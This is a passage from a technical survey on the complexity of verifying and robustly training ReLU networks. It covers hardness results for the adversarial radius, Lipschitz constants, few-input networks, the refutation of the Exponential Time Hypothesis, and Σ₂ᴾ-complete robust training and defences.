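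Conversely, the radius can be hard to approximate even when we know the Lipschitz constant exactly. The network with two adversarial regions has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin bound of ε for every formula, but its ℓ∞ radius is ε if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it is not.

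## Networks with few inputs, and the results that rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most of the reductions so far use one input for every variable, set or vertex, so a large instance becomes a network with many inputs. Some real networks have few inputs, such as the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified, which have five. Researchers also often assume that images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than their number of pixels. The radius may be easy to compute, or at least to approximate, when the number of inputs d is small.

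### Enumerating the linear regions

If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, which for two inputs is a line. Fifty lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. In general, for n hyperplanes in d dimensions, the number of regions grows at most like n^d.

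Within one region the first hidden layer is linear, so each unit in the second hidden layer again switches along a hyperplane. These hyperplanes cut the region into at most about n^d smaller ones, and each later hidden layer divides the regions again in the same way. A network with l layers, counting the output, has l − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most about n^((l−1)d) regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* describes how to list these regions and find the largest output by solving a linear program on each. To get the radius instead, we can find the distance to the nearest point with F ≥ 0 in each region where F is positive somewhere, and take the smallest.

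A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units has at most about 2.4 million regions. The aircraft networks have six such layers, and raising the one-layer bound to the sixth power gives about 10³⁸. That is far less than 2³⁰⁰, but searching that many regions is still infeasible.

### Fixed-parameter tractability and W[1]-hardness

The running time is bad because d is in the exponent of n. With 1,000 units in one hidden layer, going from five inputs to six multiplies the largest possible number of regions by about 166. A running time such as 2^d · N², where N is the length of the network's description, would be much better because d affects only a separate factor. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with parameter d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where f can be any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d.

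Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems. An algorithm can search for a vertex cover of at most k vertices by picking an uncovered edge, trying each of its two ends, and repeating, since at least one end must be in the cover. This gives at most 2^k branches, or 1,024 for k = 10, however large the graph is. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are adjacent. The obvious way to find a clique of k vertices is to try every set of that size, which takes about n^k steps on a graph with n vertices, and nobody knows how to get k out of the exponent.

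Clique is one of the hardest problems in the class W[1]. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it in time f(k) times a polynomial, with a new parameter that depends only on k. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for clique. Most researchers believe clique has no such algorithm, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption implies P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, clique has a polynomial-time algorithm.

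To prove that networks with few inputs are hard in this sense, we need a reduction in which the number of inputs depends only on k.

### From cliques to networks with k inputs

Vincent Froese and three colleagues give a suitable reduction in *Parameterized Hardness*. They start from a version of the clique problem in which every vertex has one of k colours, and the question is whether we can choose one vertex of each colour so that all the chosen vertices are adjacent to each other. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a vertex of that colour.

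Each vertex gets a whole number as its label. The labels form a Sidon set, meaning no two different pairs of labels have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 form such a set, so only 4 and 8 add up to 12, for example. For n vertices, the labels need not be larger than about n³.

These labels get around a limitation of networks with one hidden layer. A hidden unit receives only a weighted sum of the inputs, so it can't examine two inputs separately, but with a Sidon set the sum alone identifies the edge. For an edge between colours r and s whose labels add up to e, let t = x_r + x_s − e. Three units compute a spike:

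max(0, 4t + 1) − max(0, 8t) + max(0, 4t − 1)

This rises from 0 at t = −¼ to 1 at t = 0 and falls back to 0 at t = ¼. For a vertex of colour c with label w, let t = x_c − w. Three more units compute a narrower spike, which is positive only within ⅛ of the label:

max(0, 8t + 1) − max(0, 16t) + max(0, 8t − 1)

The output f is the sum of all these spikes. For each pair of colours, the edge spikes are centred on different whole numbers, so they don't overlap and together contribute at most 1. The vertex spikes of each colour also contribute at most 1 together (the paper calls their sum a penalty function, although it adds to the output). With k colours and k(k − 1)/2 pairs, f is at most k + k(k − 1)/2. If the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour, setting each input to the label of its vertex reaches this bound.

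Conversely, suppose f is more than k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 at some input. Then every colour and every pair of colours contributes a positive amount. So each x_c is within ⅛ of the label of some vertex, and for any two colours, the sum of the inputs is within ¼ of both the sum of those two labels and the label sum of some edge. These two label sums are whole numbers less than ½ apart, so they are equal, and the edge joins the two selected vertices. This holds for all pairs, so the selected vertices form a clique. The maximum of f is therefore k + k(k − 1)/2 if there is a clique, and at least 1 less if there isn't.

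For example, let the red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The edges are 1–4, 1–13, 4–21, 2–8, 2–13 and 8–13.

| Input (red, green, blue) | Vertex spikes | Edge spikes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8, 13) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2.05, 8, 13) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (−3, 8, 17) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The first input selects the only clique. If we delete the edge 8–13, no clique is left and the maximum falls to 5. The last input shows why the vertex spikes are necessary. Three real inputs can produce any three pairwise sums, so an adversary can hit three edge spikes at once without selecting three vertices.

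### Approximation with few inputs

Subtracting k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 from the output makes the maximum 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise, so an estimate within any finite factor would distinguish the two cases. Therefore, unless FPT = W[1], no algorithm with running time f(d) · N^c can approximate the largest output of a network with one hidden layer within any finite factor.

This result depends heavily on the subtraction. Before it, the maxima for k = 10 are 55 and at most 54, and the relative gap shrinks as k grows. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out good estimates when error is measured as a fraction of the output's range, whereas Soltanalian's clause networks rule them out for polynomial-time algorithms.

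The reduction also applies to the radius, though the paper doesn't state this. Let F = f − k − k(k − 1)/2 + ½ and let x be the all-zeros input, where every spike is 0. If there is a clique, the ℓ∞ radius is at most the largest label. If there isn't, the radius is infinite. We can make it exactly R instead by adding one more input u and a second adversarial region where u exceeds R. R can be as large as 2ⁿ, while the labels stay below about n³. So no fixed-parameter algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor such as 2ⁿ/n³, even with k + 1 inputs, unless FPT = W[1].

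Having few inputs does help with some related questions. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) examines whether a ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. Deciding that it never does is coNP-complete in general, but the paper gives an algorithm whose running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. For five inputs the first factor is 7,776, however many units the layer has. The paper also proves that verification is coNP-hard for essentially every input region that contains a ball, so the hardness doesn't come from the corners of a cube.

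### Lipschitz constants and input-convex networks

*Parameterized Hardness* extends the clique reduction to Lipschitz constants. It passes the shifted output through one more ReLU unit, which gives a network that is zero everywhere if there is no clique and positive somewhere if there is one. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 exactly when there is no clique, so no fixed-parameter algorithm can approximate it within any finite factor for networks with two hidden layers unless FPT = W[1].

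The paper proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in every ℓp norm. The proof adds an input y and multiplies every bias by y. The output then scales in proportion to the inputs, so the Lipschitz constant equals the largest absolute output on the unit ball. The proof also multiplies the biases by a small factor ε, which makes this largest output close to ε times the maximum of f. For the graph with six vertices, ε is 1/756, and the constant is at least 5.5/756 if the graph has the clique and at most 5/756 if it doesn't.

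These spikes need negative output weights. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are at least 0, so the output is a convex function of the input. For such networks, the difficulty of finding the Lipschitz constant depends on the norm:

- In the ℓ1 norm, we need the largest and smallest slope in each coordinate, which takes 2d linear programs.
- In the ℓ∞ norm, where the absolute slopes add up, we need one linear program for each pattern of plus and minus signs, or 2^d in total.

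The ℓ1 constant can be computed in polynomial time, and the ℓ∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable. With ten inputs, computing the ℓ1 constant requires solving 20 linear programs, and computing the ℓ∞ constant requires solving 1,024.

A similar count works for the radius if F itself is input-convex, because a convex function takes its largest value over a polytope at a corner. The ℓ1 ball has 2d corners and the ℓ∞ ball has 2^d, so with five inputs we can check whether a ball is safe by running the network 10 times for ℓ1 or 32 times for ℓ∞, and then find the radius by bisection.

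This approach fails for ℓ2 because a round ball has no corners. In August 2026, Das, Froese and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that computing the ℓ2 constant of an input-convex network exactly is W[1]-hard, even with one hidden layer. Whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable had been an open problem. Their theorem covers every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. An AI pipeline and two other groups independently proved the ℓ2 case at about the same time.

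As in Scaman and Virmaux's networks, the ℓ2 constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the hidden units' weight vectors. Das and colleagues' reduction from coloured clique uses two inputs per colour. In the plane of those two inputs, the sums of suitable weight vectors lie on or close to a circle, and each of these points represents a vertex. The points are all about equally far from the origin, so choosing one vertex over another gives no advantage in length until the network also encodes the edges.

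Approximation is much easier here than exact computation. *Parameterized Hardness* cites a randomised algorithm by Vladimir Shenmaier that finds the longest vector up to a relative error ε in time (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial. For five inputs and an error of 10%, the first factor is 21⁵, or about 4 million. So the ℓ2 constant of an input-convex network with one hidden layer is tractable to approximate when the network has few inputs.

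### One input and many layers

The bound n^((l−1)d) also has the number of layers in its exponent, so it grows exponentially with depth even with one input and four units per layer. Li and colleagues used a tent network to show that a single input can be enough for hardness, but their network needed wider layers for longer formulas. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, from October 2026, proves that deciding whether some input in [0, 1] produces a permitted output is NP-complete even with four units per layer.

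The proof encodes an assignment to n variables as a number with n digits after the point in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Every encoding lies either between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1, so the function that gives the first digit can rise continuously from 1 to 3 in the gap. Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2.

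The network tests one clause at a time and stores the results in a second number p, which starts at 0:

1. Replace p by ¾ + p/4. This marks the new clause as false and moves the earlier results one digit to the right.
2. Read the digits of the input in order. At the first literal that makes the clause true, subtract ¾ from p.
3. Move each digit to the end of the input after reading it, so that the input is back in its original order for the next clause.

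In base 4, p then has the digit 0 for each true clause and the digit 3 for each false one, and the final layers count the 3s. For the formula (a or not b) and (not a or b), the input 7/16 gives p = ¾, so one clause is false. The input 5/16, which stands for "true, true", gives p = 0, so both clauses are true.

Three units per layer are enough if the input has to be a valid encoding. Most numbers in [0, 1] are not valid encodings, so the full construction must also check the input. The check is based on a map that removes the first base-4 digit if it is 1 or 3 and otherwise returns 1. Applying this map n times gives 0 only at the 2ⁿ valid encodings, which for two variables are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The network uses a continuous approximation of the map, and a fourth unit carries the resulting error value while the other three test the clauses.

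Håstad's 7/8 gap survives the translation. For networks with three units per layer and valid encodings as inputs, and for every constant η > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish these two cases, where m is the number of clauses:

- The smallest output is 0.
- The smallest output is at least (1/8 − η)m.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest output with an additive error of at most (1/16 − η)m. For m = 1,600 clauses, the smallest output is either 0 or nearly 200, and no such algorithm can guarantee an error even slightly below 100. With a fourth unit per layer, approximation remains hard when the inputs can be any real numbers between 0 and 1.

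We can turn this into a result about the radius by clipping the input to [0, 1] and giving the rival label to outputs below a threshold inside the gap. Let x = 0. If x already has the rival label, the smallest output must be 0. Otherwise, the radius at x is finite if the smallest output is 0 and infinite if it is above the gap. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for the radius, even with one input and four units per layer.

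Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one unit per layer, because such a network computes a monotone function with polynomially many pieces. Nobody knows whether verification is hard for widths 2 and 3 when the input can be any real number in [0, 1].

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, the November 2026 paper that proves hardness with a tolerance of δ in the output, also studies networks of width 4 that repeatedly take their own output as input, much as a controller acts repeatedly on a system. Deciding whether such a network can reach a target region within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a string of T marks. If T is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide it.

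### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

To show how slow an algorithm has to be, researchers needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1]. They used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP.

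If ETH were true, no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices in time f(k) · n^o(k), where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k. The clique reduction uses k inputs, so *Parameterized Hardness* concluded that no algorithm solves the corresponding network problems in time f(d) · N^o(d). This made enumerating linear regions look essentially optimal, and Das and colleagues drew the same conclusion for input-convex networks.

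ETH turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an internal Claude model's algorithm, which decides 3-SAT and also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), multiplied by a polynomial factor.

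This is only slightly faster than exhaustive search. Even without the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is still ¾ · n when n = 2⁶⁴, and it falls to ½ · n only when n = 2²⁵⁶. The constant makes the running time much worse. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

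The lower bounds that assumed ETH could still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they no longer follow from anything researchers believe. The table lists the main results by the assumption each needs.

| Result | Assumption | Still supported? |
|---|---|---|
| No factor of 0.99 ln n for the ℓ1 radius in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | yes |
| No finite factor for the radius in polynomial time, even with one input and four units per layer | P ≠ NP | yes |
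| No f(d) · N^c algorithm for the largest output, within any finite factor | FPT ≠ W[1] | yes |
| No f(d) · N^c algorithm for the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of input-convex networks | FPT ≠ W[1] | yes |
| No f(d) · N^o(d) algorithm for the largest output or for these Lipschitz constants | ETH | no |
| At least 2^(cm) steps, for some c > 0, to decide whether a layer of m units is injective | ETH | no |
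| Weng and colleagues' corollary on subexponential-time approximation of the radius | ETH | no |

The new algorithms don't automatically speed up verification either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that they carry over to problems such as vertex cover and independent set, which reduce to 3-SAT without adding too many variables. Fortnow notes that they don't give a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for it still take about 2^(n/2) steps.

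Subset Sum is easy to express as a network with one hidden layer:

F(z) = Σ |zᵢ − ½| − |Σ aᵢzᵢ − b|

On the cube, F reaches n/2 only at a corner that selects numbers that sum to b. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, that corner is (1, 0, 1). The network has 2n + 2 hidden units, so a verifier that took 2^o(h) steps on networks with h hidden units would solve Subset Sum in 2^o(n) steps, much faster than any known method.

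### Which bounds a weaker hypothesis restores

On its own, the assumption FPT ≠ W[1] rules out running times of f(d) · N^c but still allows much faster algorithms. For example, it allows a running time of N^√d, which for 100 inputs would be N¹⁰ instead of N¹⁰⁰. Molter recovers some of the lost running-time bounds under this assumption and proves seven more, but those concern graphs and set systems.

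Another option is to weaken ETH itself. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Pasin Manurangsi with "ETH-hardness" in its title. On October 27, 2026, Manurangsi posted a new version with "Almost-ETH-hardness" in the title.

Suppose that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(n^0.99) steps, even when the number of clauses is only proportional to n. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n log log n / √log n is eventually larger than n^0.99. The assumption restores bounds like those in Weng and colleagues' corollary, though possibly with smaller exponents. If a reduction turns a formula with n variables into a network of length N ≤ n^a, then an algorithm that takes 2^(N^c) steps on the network decides the formula in about 2^(n^(ac)) steps. The assumption rules this out for every c below 0.99/a.

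It also restores most of the bound for networks with few inputs. The argument takes four steps:

1. Turn the formula into a graph that has a valid colouring with three colours exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The standard reduction needs a number of vertices proportional to n.
2. Divide these vertices into k groups. For the clique problem, create one vertex for each valid colouring of a group, and join two of them if the colourings don't conflict. A clique with one vertex from each group is then a valid colouring of the whole graph.
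3. Build the clique network. It has k inputs, and its length N is 2^O(n/k).
4. Run a supposed N^√d algorithm on it. With d = k, this takes 2^O(n/√k) steps.

If k is about n^0.1, the total running time is 2^O(n^0.95), which the hypothesis rules out. So no algorithm can find the largest output in N^√d steps, even with an extra factor such as 2^(d²). Other choices of k rule out N^(d^c) steps for every c below 0.99.

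The weaker hypothesis doesn't restore the full N^o(d) bound. An exponent such as d/log log d is still possible, because it would speed up 3-SAT by too little to contradict the hypothesis. An exponent like √d is also possible if the running time includes a factor f(d) that grows extremely fast, since k has to grow with n in this argument and f(k) could then exceed 2^(n^0.99).

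## Training a network to have a large radius

The earlier sections covered how to measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a fixed network. Many training methods search for weights that make this distance, the radius, large at the training examples. In the worst case, finding such weights is harder than measuring the radius of a single network.

### One more quantifier

Ordinary training only requires weights that make the network label every example correctly. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all of which output only 0 or 1. The problem is in NP because anyone can quickly check proposed weights by running the network on every example and comparing its outputs with the correct labels.

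The problem in robust training is to decide whether there are weights that give every input within distance r of x the same label as x. Checking whether given weights do this is coNP-complete.

This question has two quantifiers, "there are weights" and then "for every input". The class Σ₂ᴾ contains the questions of this form, whose answer is yes exactly when there is a short string u such that, for every short string v, a polynomial-time algorithm accepts the instance together with u and v. Here u is the weights and v is an input in the ball. NP and coNP are the special cases without v and without u, respectively.

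If P = NP, then Σ₂ᴾ also equals P, because a polynomial-time algorithm could handle the inner quantifier and leave an NP question. So Σ₂ᴾ-hardness is no better than NP-hardness at ruling out polynomial-time algorithms. The difference matters for a training program that can call a perfect verifier, which answers every safety question instantly. Such a program could solve every problem in NP or coNP in polynomial time. It couldn't do the same for a Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem unless the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes we get by adding more quantifiers, collapses to its second level, which most complexity theorists think it doesn't.

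A milder assumption, NP ≠ coNP, is enough to separate the classes themselves. According to *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (2024), this is equivalent to NP ≠ Σ₂ᴾ, and it makes a Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem strictly harder than every problem in NP and coNP. The paper proves Σ₂ᴾ-hardness for another nested task, in which one optimisation problem has a second one in its constraints.

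### Splitting a formula between weights and inputs

Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that choosing robust weights for a ReLU network is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, in the ℓ∞ norm and in every other ℓp norm. An instance of their problem fixes the input x, the radius, the architecture and a polynomial-time test that says which weights are allowed. The trainer chooses among the allowed weights. (The printed definition says that *if* the weights are allowed, then the ball is safe, and any forbidden weights would satisfy that. The proof uses "and".)

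They reduce from a version of 3-SAT with two groups of variables. The question is whether we can set the first group so that no setting of the second group satisfies the formula. Take the clauses

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or not p)

where p belongs to the first group and a and b to the second. If p is true, the last clause forces a to be false, and then the first two clauses contradict each other. If p is false, setting a to true satisfies everything. The answer is therefore yes, with p true.

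The network has one adjustable weight for each variable in the first group, and the test allows only the values 0 and 1. It has one input for each variable in the second group. The input x is the centre of the cube, (½, …, ½), and the radius is ½. The network works in three steps:

1. It rounds each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. A continuous function can't do this for all real numbers, so Marro and Lombardi assume that inputs have fixed precision, as pixels do. If neighbouring values are μ apart, then (max(0, t) − max(0, t − μ))/μ is 0 for every t up to 0 and 1 for every larger t that can occur.
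2. It evaluates the formula on the weights and the rounded inputs.
3. It returns label 1 if the formula is true and the input is not x itself, and label 0 otherwise.

The centre gets label 0 whatever the weights are. An adversarial example is an assignment to the second group that satisfies the formula, so the weights are robust exactly when no such assignment exists.

One training example is enough to make the problem hard, because the ball around it contains inputs for all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables in the second group. Training on any number of examples is at least as hard, since it includes this case.

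### How large the trained radius can be

Marro and Lombardi state their theorem for exact robustness, but their network also creates a gap in the radius. If some allowed choice of weights makes the network robust, then with those weights it has no adversarial example at any distance. Otherwise, for every allowed choice of weights, an adversary can change the label by moving each coordinate by μ. The best ℓ∞ radius is therefore either infinite or μ, and telling the two apart is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

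An infinite radius is a strange goal for training, though, because a network reaches it by giving every input the same label. If all the weights were free, the trainer could achieve this by setting them to zero. The hardness depends on freezing most of the weights, and Marro and Lombardi don't require the network to be accurate on anything else.

We can make this less artificial by reusing the two adversarial regions from the earlier construction for a fixed network. The construction below is not in their paper, and nobody seems to have published a gap result for the trained radius. Let x be the all-zeros input and let ε be at most ½.

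- A variable in the second group has an input u, and its two literals get the values u and −u, as before.
- A variable p in the first group has a hidden unit that ignores the inputs and outputs some number t ≥ 0, which the trainer sets through the unit's bias. The literal p gets the value t − ½ + 2ε, and "not p" gets ½ − t + 2ε.
- An extra clause contains only a new second-group variable w, so that x never satisfies all the clauses.

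A is again the minimum, over all clauses, of the largest literal value. With one more input v, the network computes

F = max(A − ε, v − 1)

Suppose that some setting of the first group leaves the formula unsatisfiable. The trainer sets t to 1 for true and 0 for false, so among the first group's literals, only the true ones have values above ε. An input that made A exceed ε would give a satisfying assignment, so no such input exists. Only the region v > 1 is left, so the radius is exactly 1.

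If no such setting exists, choosing fractional values doesn't help the trainer. The values of p and "not p" add up to 4ε, so at least one of them is 2ε or more. We can treat the literals with value at least 2ε as true, find a satisfying assignment for the second group, and set its inputs just above ε or just below −ε. The ℓ∞ radius is then at most ε for every choice of biases.

In the example with three clauses and ε = 0.001, the radius is 0.001 while t is below 0.501 and jumps to 1 when t reaches 0.501. A second training example, with v = 2 and all other inputs 0, always gets the rival label, so the network never gives every input the same label.

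Since ε can be as small as 2⁻ᵏ for any polynomial k, it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard to approximate the best trained radius within an exponential factor. The biases can be any real numbers, but the other weights are frozen. This is closer to adjusting a few parameters of a finished network than to training one from scratch. Nobody has proved a comparable result for training from scratch.

### A defence that is harder to fool than to run

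Marro and Lombardi suggest that the extra quantifier helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. The evidence is indirect, since the theorem concerns specially built networks, but they point out that two-quantifier formulas are also much harder than ordinary ones for real solvers.

Counter-Attack is a defence that reverses the asymmetry. It checks each input when it arrives, without changing the network's weights. Given an input y, it runs an exact attack to find out whether any input within distance r of y has a different label. If one does, it flags y for a person or a slower system to examine. Otherwise, it returns the network's label.

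Suppose an adversary changes x into some y within distance r that has a different label. Then x is a point within distance r of y with a different label, so the attack on y succeeds and the defence flags y. An adversary limited to distance r therefore cannot cause a wrong label without the defence flagging the input.

An adversary allowed larger perturbations must find a y that has a different label *and* whose own ball of radius r is safe. Marro and Lombardi prove that this task, which has two quantifiers, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Their reduction stores two variables in each input coordinate. The first variable depends on which half of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the coordinate, and the second depends on which quarter within that half. With r = 0.4, an adversary who moves a coordinate to 0 makes the first variable false. The defence's ball then reaches up to 0.4, so it contains points in both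 lower quarters but none in the upper half. The defence therefore checks both values of the second variable while the first stays as the adversary chose it.

| Task | Form of the question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find an adversarial example | there is an input | NP-complete |
| Show that a ball is safe | for every input | coNP-complete |
| Choose robust weights | there are weights such that, for every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
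| Run Counter-Attack on one input | there is an input | NP-hard |
| Fool Counter-Attack beyond its radius | there is an input such that, for every input near it | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

The defence requires solving an NP-hard problem for every input, while an adversary needs to succeed only once. The defence also flags legitimate inputs that lie near a border. Marro and Lombardi expect it to be easy to fool in practice when the adversary's budget is far larger than r. Using a faster, inexact attack in the defence removes the guarantee, because the attack can miss an adversarial example, although the inexact attacks they tested on small networks usually found one almost as close as the nearest.

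### Where gaps above NP come from

Robust training includes the case where the trainer has nothing left to choose, so the earlier gap results already make it NP-hard to approximate the trained radius. Håstad's 3-SAT problem, with its gap at 7/8, is in NP, because an assignment that satisfies enough clauses proves which side of the gap a formula is on. A reduction from it can therefore show only NP-hardness. To prove Σ₂ᴾ-hardness, we have to reduce from a problem with two quantifiers and preserve their order.

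The reduction to the two-region network could start from the question of whether a formula is satisfiable, because the network's radius is ε if the formula has a satisfying assignment and 1 if it has none. Other quantities change more gradually. Adversarial training, for example, minimises the largest loss in the ball over the network's weights. If changing one clause moves that loss only slightly, the reduction has to start from formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable.

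The PCP theorem provides such a gap for ordinary formulas, but there a single party writes the whole proof. With two quantifiers, one party chooses first and the other responds. Researchers therefore extended the theorem to debates, in which two opponents take turns writing and a checker reads only a few bits. *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2002) lists the resulting gap. For a formula with two groups of variables, let q be the number of clauses that the second group can satisfy however the first group is set. Approximating q within some constant factor is as hard as any problem in Π₂ᴾ, the class of questions whose negations are in Σ₂ᴾ.

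*On the Hardness of Satisfiability with Bounded Occurrences in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Haviv, Regev and Ta-Shma, 2007) proves that the gap remains when each variable occurs at most B times, for some constant B. Either every setting of the first group of variables allows the second group to satisfy every clause, or some setting of the first group leaves at least a fixed fraction of the clauses false however the second group is set.

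This gap also applies to Soltanalian's clause network, whose largest output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true together. If the trainer sets each input in the first group to 0 or 1 and the adversary chooses the remaining inputs, the smallest worst-case output that training can reach is q/3, which is therefore hard to approximate within some constant factor. The hardness holds even for sparse networks, because each clause connects each of its variables to two hidden units, so every input feeds at most 2B hidden units.

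Published gap results for training concern quantities other than the robustness radius. *Why ReLU?* (2026) considers ordinary training, without an adversary, of deep networks with polynomial activation functions. It proves that even distinguishing a loss of at most *a* from a loss of at least *b*, for fixed *a* < *b*, is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

### The smallest set of inputs that settles the label

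The closest published gap for ReLU networks and balls comes from research on explanations. A robust sufficient reason is a set S of input coordinates such that, if we fix the coordinates in S at their values in x, the label stays the same however we change the others within a given radius. A small set of this kind shows a user which parts of the input determined the label.

We consider the network F = max(0, x₁) + 2·max(0, x₂) − 2 within an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5 around the origin. If we hold x₂ at 0, F is at most −0.5, so {x₂} is a sufficient reason. If we hold only x₁ at 0, F can reach 1, so {x₁} is not sufficient.

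Checking a proposed set is a safety question with some coordinates held fixed, so it is in coNP. Finding a smallest set adds an existential quantifier over sets. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, and that approximating the size of the smallest set within a factor of n^(1/2 − e) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for every e > 0, where n is the number of inputs. If we only replace the other coordinates with one fixed baseline, the universal quantifier over their values disappears and the exact problem is NP-complete.

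Solutions are hard to check, as with the largest safe radius, but gap arguments still work. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) defines a gap for Σp2 problems the same way as for NP problems.

The gap that Bassan and colleagues use comes from Christopher Umans's work on shortest implicant cores. Take a formula that joins several terms by "or", where each term joins literals by "and". An implicant is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever the other variables are, and the task is to find the smallest part of a given implicant that still does so. For example, {a, b} is an implicant of

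(a and b) or (a and not b) or (c and d)

but {a} is enough, because b can then take either value.

Dick and Umans report that this size is Σ₂ᴾ-hard to approximate within n^(1 − e), where n is the length of the formula. The proof uses dispersers rather than a version of the PCP theorem, and Dick and Umans remark that tight results seem hard to get using that theorem. Dispersers are sparse graphs in which every large enough set of vertices on one side has neighbours almost everywhere on the other. In *Optimization Problems in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, Umans (2006) explains that they are used to build error-correcting codes.

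A network can compute the formula, and we take x to be a corner where the implicant's literals are true. But a sufficient reason may hold any coordinate, while a core may use only literals from the given implicant. Bassan and colleagues therefore join many copies of the formula by "and", and give each copy its own version of the variables outside the implicant, so that holding one of these variables affects only its own copy. They use k + 1 copies to test for a set of size k. For the gap we need enough copies to handle larger sets as well, and n + 1 always suffice.

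The exponent is ½ because of the copies. A formula of length 1,000 can become a network with about a million inputs, so a gap of nearly 1,000 is only about the square root of the number of inputs.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

The reductions above choose the worst possible network, but cryptography also gives hardness results for random data. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) constructs tasks that have an efficient classifier tolerant of large changes to the input, although learning any non-trivial robust classifier is computationally hard. It builds on work by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who had shown this for small changes by assuming that large numbers are hard to factor.

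A simplified task shows how this can happen. Each example contains its label, 0 or 1, in one coordinate. It also contains a random string of bits and a masked copy of the label. The mask is the sum, modulo 2, of the string's bits at certain secret positions, flipped 1% of the time. The string and the masked label are stored in an error-correcting code, so they can be recovered after small changes.

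An ordinary learner reads the label from the unprotected coordinate and is always right until an adversary changes that coordinate. Anyone who knows the secret positions can decode the string, remove the mask and be right 99% of the time, whatever the adversary does. A robust learner that doesn't know the secret positions has to infer them from sums that are occasionally wrong, which is the problem of learning parity with noise. Gaussian elimination would solve it quickly if every sum were correct, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the noisy version.

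Marro and Lombardi describe learning parity with noise as NP-hard, which is true for worst-case equations. For random equations, as in these tasks, the hardness is an assumption. No such assumption is needed to show that statistical query algorithms, which use only averages over the data, fail on the task, because almost all secrets give almost the same averages. Bubeck and colleagues had also found a task that no efficient algorithm of this kind can learn robustly.

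Degwekar and colleagues call their result win-win because if we can't quickly learn an efficient robust classifier for some task, we can use the task to build new cryptographic tools.

### Stable networks of a different size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, study an obstacle unrelated to running time. They prove that for certain classification tasks, once there is enough data, every accurate ReLU network of a given architecture is unstable, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to some of the training or validation inputs make its answers wrong. However, a larger network exists that is both accurate and stable on the same data.

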